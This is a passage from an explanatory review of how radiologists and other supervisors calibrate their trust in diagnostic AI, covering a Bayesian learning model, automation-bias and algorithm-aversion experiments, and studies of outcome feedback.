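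That condition is hard to meet, and in the running example no weight meets it. If the supervisor flags a woman whom the better machine passes, her reading alone implies a 5.1% chance of cancer and the machine's implies 0.1%. With equal weights the average is 2.6%, which is above the threshold of 1.5%. The average also exceeds the threshold when only the machine flags the woman. So the supervisor biopsies everyone whom either reader flags, whatever she thinks of the machine, and she eventually concludes from the machine's false alarms that it is the worse type. If she puts more than 84% of the weight on her own reading, she correctly learns that the machine is better but never acts on its advice. The theorem applies when prevalence and threshold are both 50%, but only if the weight on her own reading is between 47% and 54%.

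The earlier limit of about 1.6 (more exactly 1.57) comes from Theorem 6, which deals with over-reaction to the machine's mistakes. At that limit, a false alarm cuts her odds that the machine is better to about a third of what they were, instead of half. If she reacts any more strongly, she loses trust on average even while she follows her own reading.

Counting unverified cases partly protects a supervisor who overreacts to mistakes. Theorem 6 does not cover a supervisor who does both, but the same calculation shows that, if she gives unverified cases full weight, she still learns the truth as long as she multiplies the effect of mistakes by less than 1.53. Between 1.53 and 4.3 she wavers, and above 4.3 she permanently rejects the better machine.

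Over-reacting to mistakes can even help when the disease is common. At 50% prevalence, a supervisor who multiplies the effect of mistakes by between 1.27 and 2.0 reaches the right conclusion about either machine, because the extra suspicion keeps the supervisor from trusting the worse one.

It is harder to say how strongly real people over-react. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews experiments in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperformed human judgement. One suggested explanation is that they initially expected too much of it. Under Bayes' rule, people should lose some trust after a mistake, so a drop in reliance does not by itself show that they over-reacted.

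### Machines that complement the supervisor

Theorem 7 concerns the version of the model in which neither type of machine is simply better. Suppose one type, the eager machine, finds 95% of cancers and correctly passes 80% of healthy women. If it flags a woman whom the supervisor has passed, the chance of cancer is only 1.1%, which is below the action threshold, so the supervisor should act on its flag only when she also suspects cancer. The other type, the cautious machine, finds 70% of cancers and correctly passes 95% of healthy women. If it flags a woman whom the supervisor has passed, the chance of cancer is 3.2%, which is enough to justify a biopsy.

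If the supervisor has the cautious machine and starts out with the right idea, she orders a biopsy whenever either of them flags an image, so she checks every flag the machine raises. Among 1,000 women, these flags add 70.8 to her log-odds that the machine is eager. The machine's many correct all-clears are evidence that it is cautious, but she verifies them only for women she has flagged herself. The verified all-clears, together with the few cancers that she finds and the machine misses, subtract only 28.5.

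Her belief therefore drifts towards the wrong type until she starts to require a flag from both readers, and after that no biopsy can correct it. If prevalence is 17% or lower, a supervisor with this cautious machine always ends up certain that it is eager. Above 17%, she may end up certain that it is cautious or certain that it is eager. A supervisor with an eager machine always ends up with the correct belief.

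Among 10,000 women at 1% prevalence, requiring both flags finds 56 cancers, while acting on either flag would find 94. Requiring both also avoids about 1,830 needless biopsies, but at an action threshold of 1.5%, missing 38 more cancers is as bad as about 2,500 needless biopsies, so the mistake does more harm than good. Here too, she would recognise the cautious machine if she gave unverified cases a weight above about 0.31.

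### What the authors recommend

About three weeks after the paper appeared online, ESMT Berlin published a statement with comments from both researchers. Gurkan said people lack opportunities to learn from a machine "unless they account for its advice continually" and called for "complete learning with the machines constantly, not just selectively". The statement gives no procedure for this and no number of cases to review. It also doesn't specify whether anyone must determine the true condition of patients who had no biopsy, or whether keeping track of the machine's advice is enough.

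Proposition 1 is close to Gurkan's first remark. It shows that a supervisor who accounts for all of the machine's advice will learn how good that advice is. His call for "complete" and "constant" learning goes further than the theorems. In the running example, a weight of 0.65 on unverified cases is nearly enough, and any higher weight is enough.

The supervisor could also observe the machine without letting it influence her, then adopt or reject it and stop checking. In this example, about 460 patients would take her from undecided to 95% sure, even if she ignored every unverified case. According to the paper's abstract, the findings "suggest guidelines on the decision to fully adopt or reject a machine". The model assumes that the machine never changes, but real software changes after updates, which is the best reason to keep checking.

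The theorems also concern only what the supervisor ends up believing. The recommendation therefore includes a judgement about whether the benefit to patients justifies the time that continual review would take, which cannot be derived from the theorems.

Attention may not be enough in practice, either. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) describes decision makers who apply Bayes' rule correctly to every outcome they see but still do not learn the truth, because they vary their actions too little to get the evidence they need. The paper mentions that outside data or mandated experiments could change this result. An audit sample is one such experiment. A real supervisor has more reason to want one than the supervisor in the model, because she is unsure of her own accuracy and tends to miss the same cancers as the machine. She therefore can't learn much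 about how many cancers it misses just by comparing its readings with hers.

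## How clinicians weigh machine advice against their own judgement

The supervisor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model correctly combines the machine's reading with her own for each patient, and makes mistakes only in what she learns afterwards. Real clinicians also make mistakes in combining the two. They may reject good advice (algorithm aversion) or follow wrong advice when their own judgement would have been right (automation bias). Researchers usually study this using old cases with known answers, so they can check every decision, including decisions not to act.

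### Following wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to give BI-RADS scores to 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct scores when the suggestion was right | Correct scores when the suggestion was wrong |
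|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These numbers are striking, but they are weak evidence of how often radiologists go wrong in practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient depended on the answers. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the gap between 80% and 20% combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice, and the experiment can't separate the two.

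Some of this trust was also reasonable. Someone who began with no opinion of the system and saw that its first ten suggestions were all correct could estimate an 11/12, or 92%, chance that the next one would be correct. Of the remaining 40 suggestions, 70% were correct. In effect, Dratsch and colleagues tested what happens when a system becomes less accurate and its users aren't told.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a more recent experiment, led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan, that used subtler errors. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of a system's recommendations by one category. When radiologists saw the altered advice before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When they saw it after an initial reading, they changed their answer to match it in 61 of 180 (34%).

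In the opinion piece *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane calls forming one's own reading first the "cheapest available protection" against anchoring on someone else's answer. In his experiment, reading first seems to have made almost no difference. Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the system roughly halved both rates. But the radiologists saw the heatmaps in the last of three rounds with the same mammograms, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

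Experience seems to protect people from some wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable 63% of the time without AI but only 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time with or without it.

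General training in AI may not be enough to protect physicians from wrong machine advice. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI but still reasoned less accurately when researchers planted errors in a chatbot's advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine. Much of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a second opinion.

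### When the machine misses a cancer

Planted suggestions are artificial, so *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial system's own mistakes. Ten readers from the British health service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with the system outlining suspicious areas and scoring each from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the system had missed and 14 healthy women for whom it had raised a false alarm.

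On the 14 cancers the machine missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when they had its help. In the running example, the machine misses 10 cancers among 10,000 women. At these rates, readers would catch about seven of those 10 alone and four with the machine. The real numbers would differ, because the machine was wrong on nearly half the test cases and everyone read the cases without AI first and with it second.

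The machine's false alarms made readers less likely to recall healthy women, and specificity on those 14 women rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's mammogram on which six of ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did so after the system had put three outlines on it, scored 35, 35 and 10. The system displayed an outline for any score of 10 or more, so a low score may have reassured readers. If so, readers in both groups of cases became less suspicious when the system indicated little suspicion.

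Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes the false-alarm result as a sign that readers' scepticism towards marked findings is reasonably well calibrated. That is generous, because the readers still wrongly recalled most of these women. The readers' 21% specificity without AI is further evidence that people and machines tend to make the same mistakes.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers the machine had missed, readers fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort, but such a small change seems unlikely to explain the whole drop in sensitivity. Correct AI marks can help direct readers' attention. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* reports that 12 radiologists, reading 150 mammograms, detected cancer more accurately with AI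 and looked longer at regions with lesions.

Automation bias is also hardest for a supervisor to notice when the machine misses a cancer, because no biopsy follows when she wrongly accepts the all-clear.

### Giving good advice too little weight

Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite problem in a much larger experiment. They recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists saw each image by itself, with a machine's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers told them how the machine had performed in earlier tests and showed them 50 examples of its output.

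Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order the available tests mainly for patients who already look ill. Agarwal and colleagues avoided the resulting verification bias by asking five chest specialists to assess every patient and using their average opinion as the standard. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with specialists, who could all be wrong about the same patient.

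By that standard, the machine was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of machine and radiologist would have been more accurate than 86% of them. When the radiologists saw the machine's predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the machine's shrank by 18%, but they became no more accurate on average. The clinical history, by contrast, cut their average error by 4%.

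#### The Bayesian benchmark

Someone who uses Bayes' rule with correct beliefs can't expect to do worse by receiving more information, because at worst she can ignore it. That gives researchers a benchmark for combining opinions. Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with it using a formula that can be written as

log-odds after advice = *d* × log-odds from her own information + *b* × log of the machine's likelihood ratio

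The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the machine's prediction is if the patient has the condition than if the patient doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the ratio must cover only what the prediction adds to what the radiologist already knows. The prediction adds little if it and the radiologist's judgement are both based on the same shadow in the image.

The radiologists gave the machine's evidence too little weight. In the best-fitting model, *d* was 0.88 and *b* only 0.26, so the machine's evidence got about a quarter of its full weight. The radiologists also treated that evidence as independent of their own, so they counted any overlap twice.

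Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a hazy shadow and puts the chance at 50%, which is odds of 1. The machine has picked up the same shadow and gives 30%. Compared with the 10% starting point, a prediction of 30% looks like evidence for the condition, and its likelihood ratio is

(0.3/0.7) / (0.1/0.9) = 3.9

If she treats this as independent evidence and gives it full weight, her odds rise to 3.9 and her estimate to 79%, far above her own initial estimate or the machine's. With the weight of 0.26, her estimate rises to 59%. But she has already taken the shadow into account, and the machine's lower figure is, if anything, a reason to go below 50%, so a prediction she barely trusted has still moved her estimate in the wrong direction.

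The radiologists behaved much like this when the machine's predictions were uncertain. When it gave probabilities between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although the benchmark implied lowering them. Their accuracy fell when the machine's prediction was in the middle of the range and rose when the prediction strongly indicated that a condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues also grouped the unaided assessments by how double-counting should affect them. In 25% of assessments, double-counting should still move the radiologist in the right direction and not too far, and the machine's advice reduced the average error by 0.095, on a scale where 1 is completely wrong. In 52%, double-counting could move her too far, and the advice increased the average error by 0.032. In the other 23%, double-counting should move her in the wrong direction, and the advice increased the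 average error by 0.042. Weighted by the size of each group, these gains and losses almost cancel.

#### Is this algorithm aversion?

Clinicians may give a machine's advice too little weight without being averse to algorithms. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by several radiology societies, presents algorithm aversion as the opposite of automation bias. Agarwal's radiologists underweighted the machine's advice but showed little sign of disliking the machine. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice. People often give too little weight to information from others, whether or not a machine is involved, and that could explain the result just as well.

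A trial of open-ended diagnosis fits the same pattern. According to Sánchez, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on difficult written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently failed to use much of what the model could offer. They may have dismissed its correct suggestions, or they may have asked it poor questions, which would not be aversion. The trial did not distinguish between these explanations.

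The exact weights probably depend on the machine. Agarwal and colleagues used CheXpert, a system published in 2019 that was given only the X-ray. Radiologists might give more weight to a current system, or to one they had used for years. Overlap is likely to remain a problem even then, since any system that analyses the same image as the radiologist will share some of the same evidence.

### Decisions about recall and biopsy

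A change in a probability matters to the patient only if it changes what the clinician does. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied radiologists' recall decisions on 758 Swedish screening mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists carried out double reading and consensus without AI. After a six-week break, they repeated both steps with a commercial AI system's scores and marks visible.

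| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists alone | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with the machine | 75% | 86% |
| Machine alone | 69% | 96% |

In relative terms, the machine's help lowered the radiologists' sensitivity by 7% and raised their specificity by 28%. Their results ended up about halfway between their own earlier ones and the machine's. Their unaided results were unusual, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think this was because the radiologists gradually realised how many of the women had cancer and became readier to recall them. The machine's threshold for flagging came from ordinary screening, so its advice moved their readiness to recall back towards what is usual there.

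Whether that was an improvement depends on prevalence. With the machine, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women, or about three for each extra missed cancer. The Dutch recall threshold described earlier, a 3% to 5% chance of cancer, implies that one missed cancer is as bad as about 19 to 32 false recalls, so by that standard the avoided recalls did not make up for the missed cancers. At 1% prevalence, the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would avoid about 300 false recalls per extra missed cancer, which would more than make up for it. But radiologists in ordinary screening already have a specificity of about 98%, so they have little room for such a gain.

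When the Swedish radiologists used the machine, the average time for a double reading fell by 38%, from 21 to 13 seconds. Other experiments have not found this. Agarwal's radiologists took 4% longer with the machine's predictions, and Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that the 12 radiologists in the eye-tracking study took about 30 seconds with or without the machine. The Swedish radiologists always used the machine on their second pass through the same mammograms, so they may simply have become quicker.

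The evidence on the decision to biopsy is more limited. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented patients. For each patient, the residents chose between a biopsy, more imaging, a short-term follow-up and ordinary annual screening. They also saw an AI estimate of the patient's cancer risk, which either agreed with the experts' opinion or contradicted it.

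The residents chose correctly in 84.0% of cases with a good estimate and 67.3% with a bad one. Nearly all of this difference came from the junior residents, whose score fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. When the patient had cancer and the estimate was falsely low, they chose correctly only 48% of the time, compared with 92% when it was right. Residents who had completed their breast imaging rotation scored about 90% with both good and bad estimates.

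Real mistakes would probably be harder to spot. The bad estimates differed from the good ones by at least 33 percentage points and contradicted the written findings, so anyone who could interpret those findings could tell something was wrong. The advanced residents gave the bad estimates a median confidence score of 1 out of 5. Taib's far more experienced readers had to find the cancer in the image themselves, and they did much worse when the machine missed it.

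One aim in thyroid ultrasound is to avoid needless biopsies. Li and Wang (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* that the reduction in such biopsies reported for ThyNet, a prominent system, came from a simulation. They also warn against equating experiments on stored images with live scanning, where the operator chooses which images the machine receives. A poor choice could lead both the operator and the machine to a wrong assessment. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* says that no comparable experiment has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong advice while they scan a patient.

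### How one clinician can make both mistakes

A single habit can lead the same clinician to rely too much on the machine for one patient and too little for the next, so these results don't necessarily mean that some clinicians are gullible and others stubborn.

In the example of the hazy shadow, a radiologist who gave the machine a weight of only 0.26 still changed their estimate too much. The same weights have a very different effect in the running mammography example, where prevalence is 1% and the readers' errors are independent. Suppose the supervisor knows she has the better machine. The table shows the probability of cancer she would estimate if she combined the readings correctly, and the probability she would estimate if she used the weights from Agarwal and colleagues.

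| Her reading | Machine's reading | Her reading alone | Combined correctly | Combined with the estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | 5.1% | 32.7% | 11.9% |
| Pass | Flag | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Flag | Pass | 5.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

With an action threshold of 1.5%, she should follow the machine whenever they disagree. Under the estimated weights, she instead follows her own judgement every time, which is the worst of the three policies compared earlier for this machine. The weights come from chest X-rays and may not apply to mammograms, but they show how a supervisor could know that the machine is better and still gain nothing from it when they disagree.

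A clinician who gives the machine's advice the same weight on every image can give it too much when it reflects evidence she has already used and too little when it reflects new evidence. To weight it correctly, she would have to know how much the machine's reading adds to her own on each image, which is hard to tell from a score.

The Swedish mammograms show something similar in practice. After seeing the machine's advice, the two readers withdrew their suspicion from 34 images with an asymmetry, and were right in 30. They did the same for 17 images with calcifications (small calcium deposits), but 12 of those women had cancer. The numbers are small, and some of these changes might have happened on a second reading without a machine, but following the machine was mostly right for asymmetries and mostly wrong for calcifications.

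In Agarwal's sample, 48% of radiologists did better with the machine, but neither their experience nor their unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones. The researchers mention later work in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more. That makes sense, because radiologists need to know when they are likely to be wrong to decide when to defer.

### What an override rate cannot show

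A clinic can easily count how often its supervisors override the machine, but a low rate is not enough to show automation bias, nor a high one aversion, because the rate doesn't show whether the overrides were correct. Suppose the machine gives advice on 100 patients and is right about 80 of them, and three supervisors each override it 20 times. Anna overrides only the 20 wrong recommendations and gets all 100 decisions right. Ben overrides at random, rejecting 16 good recommendations and 4 bad ones, and gets 68 right. Clara rejects 20 good recommendations, follows all 20 bad ones and gets 60 right.

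Real data from the two Swedish readers also show that a clinician can follow the machine more often without following it less wisely. After seeing the machine's advice, one reader reversed 21% of their positive readings and the other reversed 41%. The second reader seems to have relied on the machine far more, but 69% of that reader's reversals were correct, compared with 62% of the first reader's.

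To distinguish automation bias from the rejection of good advice, researchers need to know, for each patient, what the clinician thought before seeing the advice, what the advice was, and whether the patient had the disease. They can then measure automation bias by counting how often clinicians switched to the machine's answer when they were right and it was wrong. They can measure the rejection of good advice by counting how often clinicians kept their own answer when they were wrong and the machine was right.

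Even these counts should be compared with the Bayesian benchmark. A supervisor who sensibly follows a very accurate machine will sometimes make a mistake by doing so. An experiment that counts only those mistakes will make her look gullible, because it leaves out the errors she avoided by following the machine.

Clinicians can also change their minds for different reasons. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed a score after seeing AI output. Some had noticed a finding they had overlooked, while others had trusted the machine more than themselves. Looking at the image again is a better reason to change a score than deferring to the machine, but the records show the same change either way.

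Pesapane advises radiologists to write one line whenever they disagree with the machine, and suggests that after a year the record will show where the tool fails in their department. But the clinic also needs outcomes to learn whether the radiologist or the machine was right, and it often lacks them when a radiologist has overridden a flag. The record also misses cases where radiologists accept a false all-clear without first forming their own opinion, because no disagreement arises.

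## What feedback does to reliance

One remedy for these missing outcomes is to tell supervisors how more of their cases turned out. This always works for the supervisor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model. In real people, though, outcome feedback usually moves reliance in the right direction, but there is little evidence that it teaches them which of the machine's recommendations to reject.

### Radiologists who saw their own scores

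The most relevant experiments with clinicians concern prostate cancer. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, asked eight radiologists to look for clinically significant cancer on MRI scans. In Study 1, each radiologist read 75 scans, giving an initial diagnosis alone and a final one after seeing the machine's yes-or-no answer and its outline of any suspicious area.

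Study 2 began at least 30 days later. Each radiologist first saw a page showing their own accuracy in Study 1, the machine's accuracy, and the accuracy they had reached with its help. They had to answer a question about these figures before going on. They then read 100 scans, half of them from Study 1, and this time the machine's answer was visible from the start.

| Share of correct diagnoses | Machine alone | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with the machine |
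|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, all 75 scans | 69.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| Study 2, all 100 scans | 76.0% | not measured | 69.6% |
| The 50 shared scans, in Study 1 | 70.0% | 62.5% | 65.7% |
| The 50 shared scans, in Study 2 | 70.0% | not measured | 64.7% |

The feedback did not bring the radiologists up to the machine's level. Their accuracy when using the machine rose from 66.2% to 69.6%, but the machine's own accuracy rose by more, so the new scans were probably easier. On the 50 scans that appeared in both studies, the radiologists were one percentage point less accurate after the feedback, which could easily be chance.

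According to the counts in the paper's appendix, the radiologists' final answers in Study 1 went against 20% of the machine's correct answers and 35% of its wrong ones. In Study 2, they went against 18% and 32%. The radiologists therefore followed the machine slightly more often in Study 2 whether it was right or wrong, and got no better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones.

These accuracy figures weight a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. In Study 2, the radiologists diagnosed cancer 101 times on scans the machine had cleared and were right 15 times. They dismissed the machine's flags 72 times and were right 46 times. Chen and colleagues conclude that people are better at catching the machine's false alarms than its missed cancers. But a 15% chance of cancer would easily justify a biopsy at the thresholds doctors use for breast cancer, and 36% of the dismissed flags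 were real cancers. If the threshold for prostate cancer is at all similar, the radiologists' extra cancer diagnoses were reasonable, and dismissing flags did more harm.

The feedback may have done so little partly because it gave only totals, which couldn't show a radiologist which kinds of scan the machine handled badly. It was also weak evidence for deferring to the machine. In Study 1, the average radiologist's first diagnosis differed from the machine's on about 23 scans, and the machine was right on about 14 of them. If the two were equally accurate, the machine would do at least that well about one time in five.

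In surveys after each study, the radiologists' average rating of the machine's accuracy fell from 2.4 to 2.1 out of 5, and their trust in it fell from 3 to 2.5.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of feedback, because Study 2 introduced the feedback and the earlier display of the machine's answer together, with no comparison group. The earlier display alone could explain why the radiologists followed the machine a little more. Every test scan came from a man whose diagnosis had been confirmed by tissue, so even the machine's score on the feedback page covered only verified cases.

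### Comparing 74 studies

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* offers a broader but less direct comparison. Julian Berger and colleagues re-analysed 74 studies of people working with machines and measured synergy, which is how far the person and machine together outperformed the better of the two alone. Chen's radiologists had negative synergy because they did better with the machine than without it, but worse than the machine alone.

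Synergy averaged −0.17 standard deviations without outcome feedback and +0.12 with it. The estimated difference was 0.34, with a 95% interval that barely includes zero (−0.01 to 0.69). When the machine explained its output, synergy was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it, but feedback made no clear difference when there were no explanations. One plausible reading is that explanations persuade people whether or not the machine is right, and that people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to believe.

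This is weak evidence that feedback caused the improvement. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback, and none of them compared people with and without it, so the comparison is between studies with different tasks, machines and participants. For example, the original analysis of these studies found positive synergy when people were better than the machine and negative synergy when they were worse. If the 10 feedback studies happened to use tasks that people did better than the machine, they would show more synergy even if nobody had learnt anything.

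Berger and colleagues checked whether other differences between the studies could explain the result by adding the characteristics that the original analysis had considered. The direction of the result held in all 12 of their models, which is reassuring, but ten studies are too few to rule out every other difference. The studies may also understate what feedback can do. The typical study had 30 cases in a single session, and most reported only average performance, which combines the first cases with those that came after people had a chance to learn.

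### Revealing the answer after every case

Randomised experiments avoid the need to compare unlike studies, though the two largest here used members of the public and non-medical tasks. In *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) asked 800 people in one experiment and 711 in another to predict whether couples who had met at speed dating would want a second date. Participants made their own predictions, then revised them after seeing a machine's. Some of them learned after each revision what the couple had decided.

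Feedback moved people's revised predictions about 0.3 standard deviations closer to the machine's in both experiments. The machine was more accurate than most people, so this was the right direction. But accuracy improved by only about half that amount in the first experiment, and the improvement in the second was too small to distinguish from chance.

Breaking down the revisions helps explain the gap. Among people who saw no explanation of the machine's output, its advice improved 57% of predictions, with or without feedback. Helpful advice reduced their error by 43% with feedback and 31% without, while harmful advice increased it by 72% with feedback and 62% without. Like the radiologists, people given feedback seem to have relied more on the machine whether its advice was good or bad, which helped overall only because the machine was right more often than they were.

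Ahn and colleagues found that participants' trust dropped in the round after the machine's advice had made a prediction worse. The supervisor in De Véricourt and Gurkan's paper loses trust in a similar way after a false alarm. Some loss of trust is justified, but in Ahn and colleagues' study it came with larger errors in the next round.

*Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025) tested people with a less trustworthy machine. Participants guessed how many dots were in an image, saw the machine's estimate and guessed again, for 16 rounds. The machine estimated the total from three small areas near the edges of the image, but the dots were concentrated in the centre, so its estimates were always far too low. The main comparison included 1,263 people. Some learned the correct number after each round, some received an explanation of how the machine worked, some had both and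 some had neither.

People who saw the correct numbers moved away from the machine's estimates, and their guesses improved. People who saw the explanation also moved away from the estimates, but their guesses did not improve and may have got worse. Apparently they could tell that the machine was wrong but didn't know the right number. People who saw both the correct numbers and the explanation did no better than people who saw neither.

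The two projects suggest that feedback raises reliance on a good machine and lowers reliance on a bad one. The dots experiment is less convincing than it looks, because people also learned about the task from the correct numbers. Anyone who has just learned that an image held 2,000 dots can use that number as a starting point for the next image and largely ignore the machine. Biermann and colleagues found signs that many people did this. Their measure of reliance was the distance between a person's final guess and the machine's estimate, which grows whenever someone gets better at guessing and the machine stays wrong.

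The same problem affects a further test with 302 people, in which the dots were spread evenly in every second image, making the machine accurate on those images. These people had both the explanation and the correct answers, and their guesses ended up closer to the machine's when it was accurate. They may have recognised when to trust it, but good guessers would also be closer to an accurate machine without trusting it.

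In an earlier version of the work, *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (2022), Biermann, Horton and Walter compared a machine's advice to a credence good, something whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it. The later version gives this comparison little emphasis because the result depends so much on the task. But the comparison fits a machine's all-clears quite well, since clinics rarely check them.

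### Practice without answers

Experience alone doesn't seem to replace feedback. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 people photographs of 160 faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. After each answer, participants saw a machine's prediction of which side of 21 the person was on and could revise their answer. They never learned anyone's true age. Their first answers were on the right side 61.8% of the time and their revised answers 66.2%, while the machine was right 76.3% of the time. Neither their accuracy nor the way they used the advice changed noticeably over the 160 rounds.

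Half the participants were told in the instructions that the machine was about 76% accurate overall, and they saw its success rates for people over and under 21 with every recommendation. These figures made almost no difference to how they revised their answers or to their final accuracy. At the end, they estimated the machine's accuracy at 68% on average, compared with 67% among participants who had received no figures. Simply telling supervisors how well a machine performed in tests may therefore have little effect.

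They also seemed to rely on the advice most where it was least useful. When they were almost certain that someone was under 21, they gave an average probability of 2.5% that the person was older. If the machine then disagreed, they raised that probability to 32%, but Bayes' rule, using the machine's known success rates, would have raised it only to about 7%. When they leaned only slightly towards under 21 and the machine disagreed, they raised it by 8 percentage points, but Bayes' rule would have raised it by about 24. This comparison assumes that their first answers were well calibrated. If they were too sure of themselves at the extremes, some of the large revisions were sensible.

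A supervisor who sees the machine's output every day but rarely sees outcomes may also learn to imitate the machine. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), the only feedback people received was the machine's prediction. Their unaided predictions moved towards the machine's over time but became only slightly more accurate. In screening, this learning could lead the supervisor to miss more of the cancers that the machine misses.

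People can learn to use a machine selectively when they can see which cases are difficult. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, asked people to judge which way dots were moving, with help from a machine that was right 70% of the time. Participants knew the machine's accuracy and received summaries of their own. They mostly ignored the machine on easy displays, where they were right about 95% of the time, and relied on it on hard ones, where they were right only about 52% of the time. This was close to the best strategy, but the machine was equally accurate on both kinds of display, whereas in mammography it tends to fail on the cancers that people also find hard. A mammography reader who sees nothing suspicious also has no reason to think a case is difficult.

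Feedback can make people rely less on good advice. Liang and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which Arkes and colleagues asked people to use three grades to pick out honours students. A simple rule gave the right answer 70% of the time, and the instructions warned some participants that most people who tried to beat it did worse. Most participants departed from the rule anyway and scored lower than the rule would have. They departed from it more when they received feedback, perhaps because each of the rule's mistakes encouraged them to look for something better.

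### Learning over months of use

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, while a supervisor might use the same machine for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of machine assistance, more than half of them medical. Only 51 addressed the possibility that people's behaviour changes with continued use.

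Wang and Baiocchi separate effects that an ordinary trial combines. Suppose a machine improves a supervisor's accuracy by 5 percentage points when she first uses it, but after a year she checks its recommendations less carefully and gains only 2 points. The immediate effect is +5, the habituation effect is −3 and the overall effect is +2. They also define a skilling effect, which compares a supervisor who loses the machine after long use with one who never had it. A negative skilling effect means that using the machine has made the supervisor worse at working alone.

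Many trials decide at random, case by case, whether to show clinicians the machine's advice. This can give misleading results if using the machine changes how clinicians decide, because even their unaided decisions then reflect its influence. Wang and Baiocchi instead propose that some clinicians use the machine throughout, some never use it, and the rest start or stop using it at different times.

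Even a perfect learner would need many cases to work out when to follow a machine. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, consider a decision maker who has *H* levels of confidence in her own opinion and a machine that reports *B* levels of confidence. With 5 levels for her and 20 for the machine, there are 100 combinations, and she has to learn the best decision for each. They measure her regret, which is the total benefit lost compared with someone who knew the best decisions from the start. In the worst case, her regret over *T* patients grows at least in proportion to

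√(*H* × *B* × *T*)

Dividing by *T* gives her average loss per patient, which shrinks in proportion to √(*H* × *B* / *T*). If a machine reports four times as many confidence levels, she could therefore need four times as many patients to reach the same average loss.

She can learn faster if her confidence and the machine's are aligned, meaning that the chance of disease never falls when either becomes more confident that it is present. She then needs only one cut-off on the machine's scale for each level of her own confidence. The worst-case regret is at most proportional to √(*H* × *T* × log *T*), a bound that no longer depends on how many confidence levels the machine has.

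All of this assumes that she learns the truth after every decision, whatever she decided. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give the example of a doctor who decides whether to start antibiotics before a laboratory test is finished and sees the result either way. They acknowledge that other decisions don't fit this assumption. Breast screening is one of them, since most women have no biopsy.

### When only some outcomes are visible

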